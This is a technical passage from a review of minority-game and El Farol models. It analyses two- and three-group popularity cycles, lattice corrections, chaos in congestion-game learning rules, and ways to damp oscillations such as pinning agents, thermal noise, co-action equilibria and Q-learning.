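Huang and colleagues reach the same condition by requiring that a crowded option fall below the fair share in the next round. The condition is equivalent to c < k1/k2, so the carry-over factor must be smaller than the ratio of the two group sizes. Equal groups always meet this condition if there is any copying or mutation.

For five options and p = 0.5, the only possible divisions are (2, 3) and (1, 4):

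| m | c | k1 must exceed | (2, 3) | (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | possible | impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | possible | borderline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | possible | possible |

The (1, 4) division fails without mutation because the single option doesn't lose enough agents in one round. With 1,000 agents, it would alternate between 667 and 333 according to the formulas. But 333 is still above the fair share of 200, so the option loses a second time and needs another round to empty, which makes the cycle longer than two rounds.

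At m = 0.5, the single option would alternate between 600 and 200 agents, and the other four between 100 and 200. Every second round, all five options would have 200 agents, and a chance difference of one agent would decide which of them lose. At m = 1, the single option falls from 600 to 100 while the other four rise from 100 to 225, so the division is possible.

Raising p also lowers c, so more unequal divisions become possible as agents copy more. With 16 options and no mutation, a (7, 9) division requires p above 0.22, (6, 10) above 0.40, (5, 11) above 0.55 and (4, 12) above 0.67.

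A similar limit on group sizes appears in physics. A globally coupled map is a set of identical elements, each of which follows a nonlinear rule and also responds to a quantity computed from all of them. In *Dynamics of Coupling Functions in Globally Coupled Maps*, Cosenza and Parravano (2001) found that two clusters with a period of two exist only for a limited range of cluster sizes, which depends on how the shared quantity is computed. The clusters in their systems are groups of elements, however, whereas those in the minority game are groups of options.

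### Whether options in a group stay equal

The condition on k1 assumes that all options in a group have the same popularity. But copiers favour the more popular of the winning options, and in the earlier example with p = m = 0.5, a full cycle removed only about half of the gap between two options. Under the same rule, the fraction removed depends on mutation.

Suppose the group's total follows the normal cycle, so that its options average *low* in the winning round and *high* in the crowded one. An option with n agents in the winning round then has an expected popularity in the next round of

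n′ = cn + b + g·n/low

where b is the number of random redraws an option receives and g is the average number of copiers per winning option. Two options that differ by one agent therefore differ by c + g/low agents a round later. Since high = c·low + b + g, this factor equals (high − b)/low.

In the crowded round no copiers arrive, so n′ = cn + b, and the difference is multiplied by c, which equals (low − b)/high. Over a full cycle, the two factors combine to

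(high − b)(low − b)/(high · low)

This is below 1 only if b is positive. Random redraws are therefore the only thing that makes the options in a group more alike. For the group of two in the example with five options, 1,000 agents and p = 0.5, the product has these values:

| m | Difference left after one cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 0% |

At m = 0.01, a difference halves in about 77 cycles. Without mutation, differences persist indefinitely and chance adds new ones in every round, so the options drift apart.

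This drift can end a division even when the condition on k1 allows it. In the (2, 3) state without mutation, each option in the group of three averages only 222 agents when crowded. If one falls 10% below that average, it no longer exceeds the fair share of 200, so it wins when the rest of its group loses. By a rough random-walk estimate, chance alone would produce such a gap within a few hundred rounds even with 100,000 agents, and could do so within a few cycles with 1,000.

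*Two-cluster bifurcations in systems of globally pulse-coupled oscillators* (2011) treats disturbances within a cluster separately from disturbances to the distance between clusters. A two-cluster state is stable only if both kinds die out. In the minority game, too, a group's total can settle quickly while differences within the group remain.

Huang and colleagues report nearly identical popularities within each group, but they ran all their simulations with m = 1, where the product is zero. Their results therefore do not show whether the options within a group would stay equally popular at low mutation.

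### The square-lattice simulations

Huang and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a lattice, varied the minority preference p, and measured the variance of each option's popularity over a long run.

With five options, all variances were about the same as long as p was small. Above a certain value of p they separated into two branches, one for a group of two options and one for a group of three. The two branches rose as the same power of p. (The well-mixed formulas at m = 1 also give a common power, p².)

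The groups had already formed below the branching point, but options still moved between them. An option stayed in one group for a while and then moved to the other, changing the sizes from (k1, k2) to (k1 + 1, k2 − 1) or the reverse. Over a long run, every option spent time in both groups, so all options had the same variance. The branching point is the value of p at which options stop changing groups within the period of measurement.

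With 16 options there are eight possible divisions, from (8, 8) to (1, 15). As p increased, the simulations produced only the five most equal divisions, in the order (8, 8), (7, 9), (6, 10), (5, 11) and (4, 12). Several of these could be stable at the same p.

When p rose beyond about 0.8, the states disappeared in reverse order, and their branches merged. Near p = 1, an even number of options settled into two equal groups. An odd number cannot split equally, and with five options the system kept switching between (2, 3) and (3, 2).

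### Agents with no winner to copy

The correction for the lattice depends on how many copiers have only losing neighbours and so choose at random. If agents on different options are well mixed, the probability of this is

η = ρ^d

where ρ is the share of all agents who are on crowded options and d is the number of neighbours. Huang and colleagues saw only weak clustering in their lattice simulations, so they used ρ⁴.

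Out of the Np copiers, ηNp now spread evenly over all k options, and the remaining (1 − η)Np go to the winning ones. With k1 winning options, the rules become

crowded: n′ = cn + b + ηNp/k

winning: n′ = cn + b + ηNp/k + (1 − η)Np/k1

These rules conserve the number of agents. In effect, the correction lowers the share of agents who copy a winner from p to p(1 − η) and makes the others redraw at random. The probability η usually differs between the two rounds of a cycle because the crowded groups differ in size, so finding the popularities takes repeated calculation.

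These rules also cover winners whose neighbours have all lost, as in the version by Dong and colleagues. Huang and colleagues correct only for losing agents, so in their version the share of all copiers who must choose at random is ρ^(d+1) instead of ρ^d. The difference is small; for the (8, 8) state at p = 0.45, their version gives an amplitude of 237 agents instead of 222.

Both papers also seem to contain misprints. The amplitude formula of Huang and colleagues has a plus sign in the denominator, but their high and low values imply a minus sign. As printed, the formula does not reduce to the well-mixed amplitude when η is zero. The corresponding equations of Dong and colleagues conserve the number of agents only if a single option wins.

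The errors probably affect the printed formulas more than the calculations behind the graphs, since both groups report good agreement with simulations. Huang and colleagues also tested homogeneous networks with other numbers of neighbours. Dong and colleagues used random networks in which each of 250,000 agents had four neighbours.

The correction matters more when the groups are unequal. For the (7, 9) state with 10,000 agents, p = 0.45 and m = 1, the rules above give:

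| | Well mixed: high | Well mixed: low | Lattice: high | Lattice: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 7 options | 987 | 344 | 884 | 385 |
| Each of the 9 options | 844 | 344 | 812 | 424 |

The amplitude in the group of seven falls from 321 to 249, but the offset falls proportionally much more, from 40 to 9. When the group of nine is crowded, it holds 73% of the agents, and 28% of copiers find no winner. When the group of seven is crowded, it holds 62%, and only 15% of copiers find no winner. The lack of winners therefore prevents more moves into the group of seven than out of it, so the group's mean falls towards the fair share.

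### What sets the thresholds

Huang and colleagues present the condition on k1 as a qualitative explanation of why more unequal divisions appear as p rises. The order is right, but the condition cannot explain their simulations, which used m = 1. At that value c is zero, so the condition only requires k1 to be above zero, and every division, including (1, 15), should be possible at any positive p. The thresholds given above for 16 options resemble the simulated sequence, but they apply at m = 0.

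Random scatter is a more likely explanation. At m = 1, the options of the larger group exceed the fair share in their crowded round by only

(N/k) · p · k1/k2

in a well-mixed population. With 10,000 agents, 16 options and p = 0.3, this margin is 188 agents in the (8, 8) state but only 63 in the (4, 12) state. The popularity of an option scatters by about 30 agents from round to round, so in the (4, 12) state one of the twelve options will soon miss the fair share by chance.

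An option in the larger group that misses it wins along with the four options in the smaller group. Copiers then move to all five, which are crowded in the next round. The option has changed groups, and the state is now (5, 11). This matches the switching that Huang and colleagues saw below the branching point. It also explains why more unequal divisions need a higher p, since the margin is proportional to p but smaller when k1/k2 is small.

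### Why the branches merge

Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the states disappear at high p. They argue that as p approaches 1, the offset grows until it is comparable to the amplitude. An option's popularity then comes very close to the fair share in one of the two rounds, and noise can keep it from crossing. When that happens, the option wins or loses twice in a row and changes groups.

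Their well-mixed formulas do not support the first step. The ratio of offset to amplitude is (1 − 2k1/k)(1 + c)/(1 − c), and c falls as p rises, so the ratio also falls, or stays constant if m = 1. For the (4, 12) state at m = 1, the ratio is 0.5 at every p because the offset and amplitude grow equally fast with p.

The lattice correction changes this. With 10,000 agents and m = 1, the corrected rules give these values for the (4, 12) state, where the fair share is 625:

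| p | Each of the 4: high | Each of the 4: low | Each of the 12: high | Each of the 12: low | Offset/amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,026 | 261 | 747 | 491 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 922 | 134 | 789 | 526 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 724 | 35 | 822 | 592 | 0.71 |

At p = 0.95, the twelve options hold almost 99% of all agents when they are crowded. About 94% of copiers then have no winning neighbour, so they choose at random, and many return to the options that have just lost. In the next round, each of the twelve options has about 592 agents, only 33 below the fair share. These counts vary by about 24 agents, so some options will often stay crowded, lose again and join the smaller group.

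Huang and colleagues' explanation therefore holds on the lattice, but only because of the missing winners. The offset also has the opposite sign from the one they assume. In the well-mixed formulas the smaller group has the higher mean, but on the lattice at p = 0.8 and above, the mean of the four options is below the fair share.

The same calculation can give rough values of p at which each state should appear and disappear. Dong and colleagues used a binomial distribution to estimate how long a state with three groups survives. The table extends this method to two groups on the lattice. A state counts as stable if every option stays at least 3.5 standard deviations from the fair share. The scatter includes differences between options from the previous round, which copying enlarges. These estimates are derived from the model's rules and do not appear in either paper.

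| State | Appears at p of about | Disappears at p of about |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 0.17 | remains |
| (7, 9) | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| (6, 10) | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| (5, 11) | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| (4, 12) | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| (3, 13) | never | |

The estimate reproduces the order in which the states appear and disappear, and stops at (4, 12), as the simulations did. The choice of 3.5 standard deviations is arbitrary, but any value between about 3.2 and 4.2 gives the same list of states. In the estimate, states begin to disappear at a slightly higher p than the 0.8 that Huang and colleagues report.

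The estimate works less well for five options. At p = 0.45, the (1, 4) state has a margin of more than four standard deviations and should last for tens of thousands of rounds, yet Huang and colleagues report only (2, 3). The runs may not have started in the (1, 4) state. Alternatively, neighbours who copy the same winner may make similar choices, which would increase the scatter beyond the binomial value. In that case, the close match for 16 options would be partly luck.

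Simulations with different numbers of agents could test whether scatter sets the thresholds. The margins grow in proportion to N, but the scatter grows only with the square root of N. In a larger population, the states should therefore appear at a lower p and survive closer to p = 1. The condition on k1 does not depend on N.

The results of Dong and colleagues fit the first prediction for survival near p = 1. They studied three options and found the (1, 2) state stable over the whole range of p they considered. For their 250,000 agents on a random network, the estimate gives a margin of about seven standard deviations even at p = 1. With 10,000 agents, the margin would be little more than one standard deviation, and the state should break down quickly.

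## Three groups and longer cycles

In the two-group cycles, every winning option fills up past its fair share within one round. An option with very few agents can take longer, even though it has the most room, because copiers favour the more popular winning options. It wins, grows a little, wins again, and only then becomes crowded. If three options are at different stages of this process, each wins twice and loses once in every three rounds.

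Dong and colleagues found this cycle in a version of the many-option game in which agents who do not copy always redraw at random (m = 1). Their update rule is

crowded: n′ = (1 − p)N/k

winning: n′ = (1 − p)N/k + pN · n/N_win

where N_win is the number of agents on all winning options together. A crowded option falls to (1 − p)N/k, however crowded it was.

### The three-round cycle

With three options, the cycle has a low, a middle and a high value. The low value belongs to the option that has just been crowded:

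low = (1 − p)N/3

In the next round this option receives its share of the copiers:

middle = low + pN · low/(low + middle)

Multiplying out gives middle² = low² + pN · low, and therefore

middle = N√((1 − p)(1 + 2p))/3

high = N − low − middle

The cycle works only if the middle value is below the fair share of N/3, because the option must win a second time. This requires (1 − p)(1 + 2p) < 1, which simplifies to p > 0.5. With less copying, random redraws leave too many agents on the option that was just crowded, so it fills up in one round.

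For 100,000 agents and p = 0.88, the formulas give about 4,000, 19,200 and 76,800:

| Round | Option A | Option B | Option C | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 19,200 | 76,800 | C |
| 2 | 19,200 | 76,800 | 4,000 | B |
| 3 | 76,800 | 4,000 | 19,200 | A |

The 23,200 agents on A and B win round 1. Only 17% of them are on A, so about 15,200 of the 88,000 copiers choose A and the other 72,800 choose B. Those who choose A win the next round, whereas in a two-round cycle every copier loses.

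Three options can also form a two-round cycle at the same p. One option alternates between 92,000 and 4,000 agents, while the other two each alternate between 4,000 and 48,000. An average of 6,000 agents win per round, compared with 23,200 in the three-round cycle. The three-round cycle also removes the offset, because every option passes through the same three values and averages exactly N/3. By these formulas, the variance around the fair share is lower in the three-round cycle than in the two-round cycle up to p of about 0.92, and higher beyond that.

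Dong and colleagues saw the three-round cycle on sparse random networks as well as fully connected ones. It also appeared with 16 options, which formed groups of five, five and six. They report that such uneven groups are less stable than equal ones.

### How the starting split decides

Suppose one option starts out crowded and the other two have n1 and n2 agents, with n1 < n2. Dong and colleagues derive three conditions for the three-round cycle:

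- n2 < N/3. Otherwise two options are crowded at once. Both fall to the same value, and from then on they rise and fall together.
- n2 > 2·n1. The less popular option then attracts less than a third of the copiers, which keeps it below N/3 for another round.
- n2 < n1(4p − 1)/(1 − p). If n1 is too small, the less popular option grows so little that it has less than twice as many agents as the option that has just emptied. The previous condition then fails one round later.

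At p = 0.88, n2 must be between 2 and 21 times as large as n1. Three starts with 100,000 agents show what happens on either side of these limits:

| Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 / 30,000 / 60,000 | 26,000 / 70,000 / 4,000 | 80,300 / 4,000 / 15,700 | three rounds |
| 20,000 / 30,000 / 50,000 | 39,200 / 56,800 / 4,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 / 92,000 | two rounds |
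| 1,000 / 30,000 / 69,000 | 6,800 / 89,200 / 4,000 | 59,500 / 4,000 / 36,500 | two rounds |

In the top row, the middle value continues as 26,000, 15,700, 21,800, 17,600 and 20,300, closing in on 19,200 from alternate sides.

Only the upper limit on n2/n1 depends on p, and it rises with p, so as copying increases, more starting splits lead to the three-round cycle. The conditions imply that the share of all possible splits leading to this cycle is zero at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0.62 and 30% at p = 0.88, and that it never exceeds a third. A nearly even split always leads to the two-round cycle, because n1 and n2 are then too similar for the three-round cycle. A large population that makes its first choices at random will split nearly evenly, so the three-round cycle will not appear.

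### How chance ends the cycle

In a finite population, the middle option sometimes gets more than its fair share of agents by chance. The middle and high options are then crowded at the same time, both fall to the low value, and a two-round cycle begins. A return to the longer cycle is very unlikely. At p = 0.88 with 100,000 agents, the two options that now move together have about 4,000 agents each when they are low, with a scatter of only about 60. For a return, one would need at least twice as many agents as the other.

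Dong and colleagues estimate the lifetime by assuming that the middle option's popularity has a binomial distribution. If P is the probability that it stays at or below the fair share in a given round, the expected lifetime is

T = P/(1 − P)

They compared this with simulations of 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 agents, at values of p up to about 0.012 above the threshold. The lifetime grew exponentially with p − 0.5, at a rate proportional to √N.

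The square root comes from dividing the margin by the scatter. Near the threshold, the middle value is about N(p − 0.5)/6 below the fair share and its standard deviation is about 0.47√N, so the ratio is proportional to √N(p − 0.5). At p = 0.51, the formula gives a lifetime of about 2 rounds for 10,000 agents, 7 for 100,000 and 190 for 500,000.

These figures are somewhat too high because the formula assumes that every round starts from the exact cycle values, whereas deviations carry over from one round to the next. A second formula, which includes one round of carry-over, is more accurate very close to the threshold but quickly diverges further away.

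The exponential law describes only the narrow range that the simulations covered, and the binomial formula implies even faster growth beyond it. At p = 0.55 with 100,000 agents, the margin is about 930 agents and the scatter about 150, so chance would almost never end the cycle. The three-round cycle is therefore fragile near p = 0.5 but should be very durable at higher p in a large population.

### Cycles of four or more rounds

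An option can win more than twice in a row if it starts low enough. Dong and colleagues consider k groups that take turns being crowded, so that each group wins k − 1 times and then loses once. In each winning round, an option's popularity is multiplied by q = pN/N_win, and the random redraws add the low value again. The successive popularities are

low, low(1 + q), low(1 + q + q²), …

and all but the last must be below the fair share. With equal groups, this condition gives the following thresholds:

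| Length of cycle | p must exceed about |
|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 0.5 |
| 4 rounds | 0.892 |
| 5 rounds | 0.985 |
| 6 rounds | 0.998 |

The range of p shrinks quickly because the low value counts only agents who redrew at random. This value has to be smaller to leave room for another winning round, so almost every agent must be a copier. With four options, 100,000 agents and p = 0.95, for example, the number of agents on an option goes through about 1,250, 5,600, 20,600 and 72,600.

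Dong and colleagues show a four-round cycle among 16 options with 100,000 agents, and they expect longer cycles to be rare in real systems. Small numbers also make longer cycles harder to sustain. In a six-round cycle with six options and 100,000 agents, an option's lowest count is at most about 26 agents, and it varies by chance by about 5. Since the option grows from this base, a chance difference of 20% would carry through to later rounds.

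### Why period three does not imply chaos here

A deterministic system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state can lead to very different behaviour later. In their 1975 paper *Period Three Implies Chaos*, Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a system with a cycle of period three also has cycles of every other period. Such a system also has uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and move apart again.

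The theorem applies to a single number that changes by a continuous rule, and the minority game with three options meets neither condition. Three options have two independent popularities, and two numbers can cycle with period three without chaos. For example, rotating a plane by 120 degrees returns every point to its place after three steps. The game's rule is also discontinuous at the fair share, where one extra agent makes an option lose.

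Dong and colleagues report that they looked for chaotic behaviour but did not find it, and they leave the question open. Their update rule may explain why, although they do not make this argument. Options that are crowded in the same round fall to the same value and stay equal from then on, so groups can merge but never split. Once the merging stops, exactly one group is crowded in each round. That group drops to the bottom and the others keep their order, so the next most popular group is crowded next, and the groups take turns in a fixed order forever.

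With two or three groups, the popularities also settle at fixed values. With four or more, the argument determines the order but not the exact popularities. It also does not cover m < 1, where options crowded together keep part of the difference between them.

A jump in the rule also led to regular cycles in a related model. Bischi, Gardini and Merlone (2009), in *Impulsivity in Binary Choices and the Emergence of Periodicity*, studied agents who switch between two options even when the difference in payoff is extremely small, and found stable cycles of any period.

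### Chaos in congestion games

Researchers have proved chaos in congestion games, which are close relatives of the minority game. The cost of an option there rises with the number of agents who use it, so agents can respond to the size of a difference and not only to whether they won. In a common learning rule, multiplicative weights, the share x of agents on one of two options changes to

x′ = x/(x + (1 − x) · exp(r(x − s)))

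where s is the equilibrium share and r measures how strongly agents respond. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, summarise what happens. The share converges to s as long as r is at most 2/(s(1 − s)), which is 8 for two equal options. Above that limit, equal options settle into a two-round oscillation. At r = 10, for instance, each alternates between about 14% and 86% of the population. If the costs differ, a large enough r produces chaos.

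Under this rule, equal costs prevent chaos only when there are exactly two options. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) extends the proof of chaos to any larger number of options, with equal or unequal costs, if the population is large enough. Population size matters because total costs grow with the number of agents, which makes everyone respond more strongly. Under the copying rule of Dong and colleagues, agents respond only to whether they win or lose, so a larger population only makes the cycles more regular.

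*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves chaos for other standard learning rules in large populations. The usual convergence results depend on scaling the learning rate down by the highest possible congestion. Without this scaling, if costs grow as the d-th power of use, the average cost in symmetric networks can reach 2^d times the optimum, the same as if all agents moved together between two equal routes.

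Copying can also produce chaos. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos also analysed a rule in which an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent's option pays better, the first agent copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. As in the minority game, popular options are copied more often. If agents make large enough adjustments per round, this rule is chaotic when the equilibrium share is between about 44% and 56%, which includes the case of two equal options. If the equilibrium share is below a third or above two thirds, play always converges.

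The graded response is probably the important difference from the minority game. A slightly larger payoff difference makes slightly more agents switch, and over many rounds this can turn small differences into large ones. In the game of Dong and colleagues, whenever an option is crowded, its earlier popularity stops affecting later rounds. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, prove chaos for a wider class of copying rules, but they assume that the copying rate changes continuously with the shares, which excludes a rule that jumps at the fair share.

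These proofs treat all agents as alike. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) allows agents to differ in their learning rates and initial preferences. The agents use multiplicative weights to learn a two-option game inspired by the El Farol bar problem. If everyone learns slowly, play converges to an equilibrium. If the options have different costs and everyone learns fast enough, play becomes chaotic, so diversity alone does not remove the instability.

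Even then, the average share of agents on each option converges to its equilibrium value over time, much as average attendance at Arthur's bar converged to 60, but the average cost to the population is higher than in equilibrium. In the numerical examples, chaotic play was sometimes less costly than a regular cycle.

Memory can complicate the behaviour further. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) gave agents a shared belief about the risk of a rare disaster on one of two options, which they update gradually from past rounds. The equilibrium can then be stable while cycles and chaos also exist, and which of these the population reaches depends on its starting point. At very high learning rates, play becomes periodic again.

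## What damps the oscillation

A swing in popularity dies out if each overshoot of the even split is smaller than the deviation before it. Researchers have tried to achieve this by fixing some agents' choices, making choices random, and letting agents learn from their rewards. The effect of fixed agents is easiest to see in a two-option game where the overshoot equals the previous deviation on average.

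### Swings that neither grow nor shrink

In the two-option game of Zhou and colleagues, an agent who looks at its neighbours chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of neighbours on the other option. *Controlling collective dynamics in complex, minority-game resource-allocation systems* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2013) studies the case where every agent does this in every round.

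Let n be the number of agents on +1. In a well-mixed population everyone chooses +1 with probability (N − n)/N, so the expected number in the next round is N − n. The deviation from an even split, d = n − N/2, therefore becomes

d′ = −d

If 700 of 1,000 agents are on +1, the expected numbers in the following rounds are 300, 700, 300 and so on.

Chance then makes the swings larger. The agents choose independently, and their random scatter adds to the deviation in every round. The expected square of the deviation follows

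E[d′²] = (1 − 1/N)d² + N/4

and stops growing only at N²/4, its value when the whole population is on one side. From then on, each agent sees all its neighbours on the same side and switches with certainty, so n alternates between 0 and N forever.

Apart from the change of sides, this is the random drift that geneticists use to describe a gene variant with no advantage. Their standard formula gives an average of about 1.4N rounds from an even split to the all-or-nothing state, or about 830 rounds for 600 agents. Zhou and colleagues had reported swings lasting only about 30 rounds when all agents reacted. Nothing in the calculation would end the swings that soon, and the longer simulations from 2013 agree with it.

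### Fixing some of the agents

Zhang and colleagues fixed, or "pinned", the choices of a fraction ρ of the agents, half on each side. The other (1 − ρ)N agents react as before, and the expected number on +1 is

n′ = (1 − ρ)(N − n) + ρN/2

Subtracting N/2 from both sides gives

d′ = −(1 − ρ)d

The population still overshoots, but by less each time. With ρ = 0.1, a deviation of 200 agents becomes −180, then 162, then −146, and after ten rounds it is about 70.

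In the simulations, 600 agents played 10,000 rounds, either on a fully connected network or on one with an average of six neighbours. Without fixed agents, n ended up alternating between 0 and 600. Fixing 1% of the agents ended this alternation and considerably weakened the fluctuations. The three fixed agents on each side kept n between 3 and 597, and they also prevented it from alternating between those two values, because even a 1% loss per round adds up over hundreds of rounds.

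Fixed agents do not remove the random scatter that starts new swings. For a well-mixed population, the balance between scatter and decay gives a variance of approximately

σ² = (N/4)(1 − ρ)/(1 − (1 − ρ)²)

when ρN is well above 1. With the small correction for finite N, the rules imply these values for 600 agents:

| Share of agents fixed | Deviation multiplied by | Standard deviation of n |
|---|---|---|
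| 0 | −1 | 300 |
| 1% | −0.99 | 83 |
| 10% | −0.9 | 27 |
| 20% | −0.8 | 18 |

For small ρ the variance falls roughly as 1/ρ, which fits the power-law decline that Zhang and colleagues found in simulations with 201 agents. If all 600 agents flipped coins, the standard deviation would be 12. The variance per free agent stays above the coin-flip level for every ρ below 1, so fixing agents ends the herding but doesn't make the remaining agents coordinate.

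The effect is stronger if the fixed agents have many neighbours. In a scale-free network, a few agents have far more links than the rest. If a fraction ρ of agents is fixed, starting with the best connected, they make up a share √ρ of a free agent's neighbours in the type of network that Zhang and colleagues analysed, and the deviation is multiplied by 1 − √ρ each round. Fixing the best-connected 1% is then as effective as fixing a random 10%. With the best-connected 10% fixed, the deviation of 200 falls below 5 in ten rounds, compared with 70 when a random 10% are fixed. However, this method requires knowing which agents are best connected.

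Fixing agents works this well only because the others react in proportion to the imbalance. In the copying game of Huang and colleagues, the reaction does not depend on the size of the imbalance. With two options and no mutation, fixing a fraction ρ of the agents, half on each side, multiplies the amplitude by 1 − ρ, but the cycle then continues without further decay. Agents who stay put of their own accord also reduce the amplitude in that game without ending the cycle.

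### How many agents to fix, and on which side

When the fixed agents are split evenly between the sides, adding more of them always reduces the variance, if only because fewer agents are left to move. The result changes if most of the fixed agents are on one side. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling herding in minority game systems*, put between 60% and 100% of the fixed agents on +1. They used scale-free networks of 1,001 agents, fixed the best-connected agents first, and averaged over 200 runs. The variance around N/2 fell until about 40% of all agents were fixed, then rose. This optimal fraction was nearly the same across this range of splits.

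When the fixed agents favor one side, they shift the mean away from N/2. This offset can add more to the variance around N/2 than the smaller swings remove. The next table shows the expected number of agents choosing +1, out of 1,000, when all the fixed agents choose +1. It uses the mean-field theory of Zhang and colleagues, with the √ρ rule for the best-connected agents.

| Agents fixed on +1 | Chosen at random | Best-connected first |
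|---|---|---|
| 40 | 510 | 467 |
| 250 | 571 | 500 |
| 500 | 667 | 613 |

When the fixed agents are a random sample, the free agents avoid +1, but never enough to offset the fixed agents. The mean number of agents choosing +1 is N/(2 − ρ), so each additional fixed agent makes the division less even.

Well-connected agents have the opposite effect at first. The best-connected 40 agents are 4% of the population but 20% of a free agent's neighbours. Free agents therefore overestimate how crowded +1 is, and too few choose it. As more agents are fixed, more of their links are to other fixed agents, whom they cannot influence, and fewer free agents remain to compensate. The two errors cancel when the fixed agents' share of the neighbours is twice their share of the population. Under the √ρ rule, this happens when 25% of agents are fixed.

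The simulated optimum of about 40% is well above that figure. The theory assumes that each agent has very many neighbours, and the simulated optimum fell as the average number of neighbours rose from 6 to 40. Such an optimum exists only if the best-connected agents have more than twice the average number of neighbours. On a network where all agents have about the same number of neighbours, fixing agents on one side shifts the mean the wrong way from the start.

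Inequality in total winnings also had a local minimum near the optimal fraction, probably because neither side is permanently crowded at that fraction, so agents fixed on +1 win about as often as anyone else. If 250 randomly chosen agents were fixed on +1, about 571 agents would choose +1 each round, and that side would almost always lose.

### Adding noise to the choice of table

When Arthur presented the El Farol problem at a conference, the session chair, Paul Krugman, objected that it had a simple solution in which everyone tosses a coin (Sasidevan and Dhar, 2012, *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*). Coin tossing ends the oscillation, but it leaves the volatility at N.

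The thermal minority game keeps the response tables of the basic game but makes each agent's choice between them partly random. An agent uses a table with score U with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where T is a temperature. When T is near zero, the agent always uses its best table, and when T is very high, the agent ignores the scores.

The cycle for a single history shows how much this noise shrinks the crowds in the crowded phase. After an odd occurrence, tables that name the winning side are two points ahead of the others, which in the basic game brings attendance to N/2 at the even occurrence. If the other scores are level, noise changes this to an expected attendance of

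A = (N/2) · tanh(1/T)

With 1,001 agents, attendance falls from about 500 without noise to about 230 at T = 2 and 100 at T = 5. The side that won last time still attracts the larger crowd, so the winner keeps alternating, but the crowd is smaller. If T rises much further, the agents with a choice pick at random and the scores no longer help them.

### Choosing how often to switch

Sasidevan and Dhar point out that the noise in such models comes from outside, whereas a rational agent would choose how much to randomise. In their co-action game, each agent knows how many agents were on its side in the last round and chooses the probability of switching sides that maximises its expected future winnings, giving each later round λ times the weight of the one before.

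The most even split is a Nash equilibrium. If 51 agents are on one side and 50 on the other, none of the 51 losers gains by moving alone, so they all stay and lose every later round.

Sasidevan and Dhar avoid the trap with what they call a co-action equilibrium. Agents on the same side have the same information, so each assumes that all the others will choose the same switching probability as it does. Never switching is then a bad choice for an agent on the losing side, because it implies that nobody on that side switches and they all keep losing.

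With three agents, the lone winner stays and each of the two losers switches with probability p. The average share of agents who win is

1/(3 + 4p²)

If only the next round counts (λ = 0), the losers choose p = 1/2, and the average is 1/4, the same as for coin flips. As λ approaches 1, p falls towards zero and the average approaches 1/3, the highest possible. Patient losers move rarely, because a good division of the agents lasts longer that way and everyone eventually gets a turn on the winning side.

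More patience does not always make the population more efficient. With five agents, a division of two against three leads to coin flips when λ is below about 0.195. Above that, the two winners stay and the three losers switch with a probability p below 1/2. Between 0.195 and 0.737, the population becomes slightly less efficient as λ rises, because the losers choose p to narrow the gap between themselves and the winners, which lowers the total payoff.

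Only a few agents react to a small imbalance here, as among Metzler and Horn's imitators, whereas in the original many-agent cycles a large group reacts to an imbalance of any size.

### Matching the movers to the excess

Agents who know both crowd sizes can do this directly. Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, describe a rule under which agents on the larger side switch with probability

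(n_here − n_there)/(2 · n_here)

On average, exactly half of the difference then switches sides. With 701 agents against 300, each of the 701 switches with probability 0.286, so about 200 move. This leaves the sides equal except for a random error of about 12 agents. The next round reduces the error to about 3, since each error is roughly the square root of the one before.

Vemula and Biswas report that the number of rounds this kind of rule needs to reach the most even split grows only as log log N, or as log N if agents know the crowd sizes only approximately. Once play reaches that split, the same agents stay in the majority permanently unless some agents choose at random.

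The same paper shows that up-to-date information can be a disadvantage. Vemula and Biswas simulated 101 options and restricted each agent to two of them, so that many small minority games overlapped. When agents compared the current crowds at their two options, many of them could move to the same uncrowded option at once. Agents did better, at least in the larger populations, when they compared their present crowd with the one they remembered from their last visit to the other option. Their memories dated from different rounds, so they did not all move to the same option at once. However, they took much longer to settle, and some got stuck on a crowded option because they remembered the alternative as worse than it was.

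### Learning from rewards

The rules so far prescribe how strongly agents react. In reinforcement learning, agents have to find this out from their own wins and losses. A common method is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each choice in each situation. In Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, the situation is the exact number of agents who went to the bar in the last round. A win pays 1 and a loss 0. With their standard settings, an agent updates the value of the choice it has just made as follows:

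new value = 0.9 · old value + 0.1 · (reward + 0.9 · expected value in the next round)

Each agent then chooses at random, favouring the choice with the higher value, and a temperature again sets how strongly it does so. The simulations had 101 agents, who played 50,000 rounds before the measurements began. Zheng and colleagues count the agents on one side, so the volatility per agent would be 0.25 if every agent chose by coin flip.

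| Temperature | Typical play | Volatility per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | repeating cycles | about 0.25 |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | 50 against 51 in every round | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | large irregular fluctuations | above 0.25 |
| 5 or more | close to coin flips | about 0.25 |

The value for the second row follows from the split of 50 against 51, which is the best possible.

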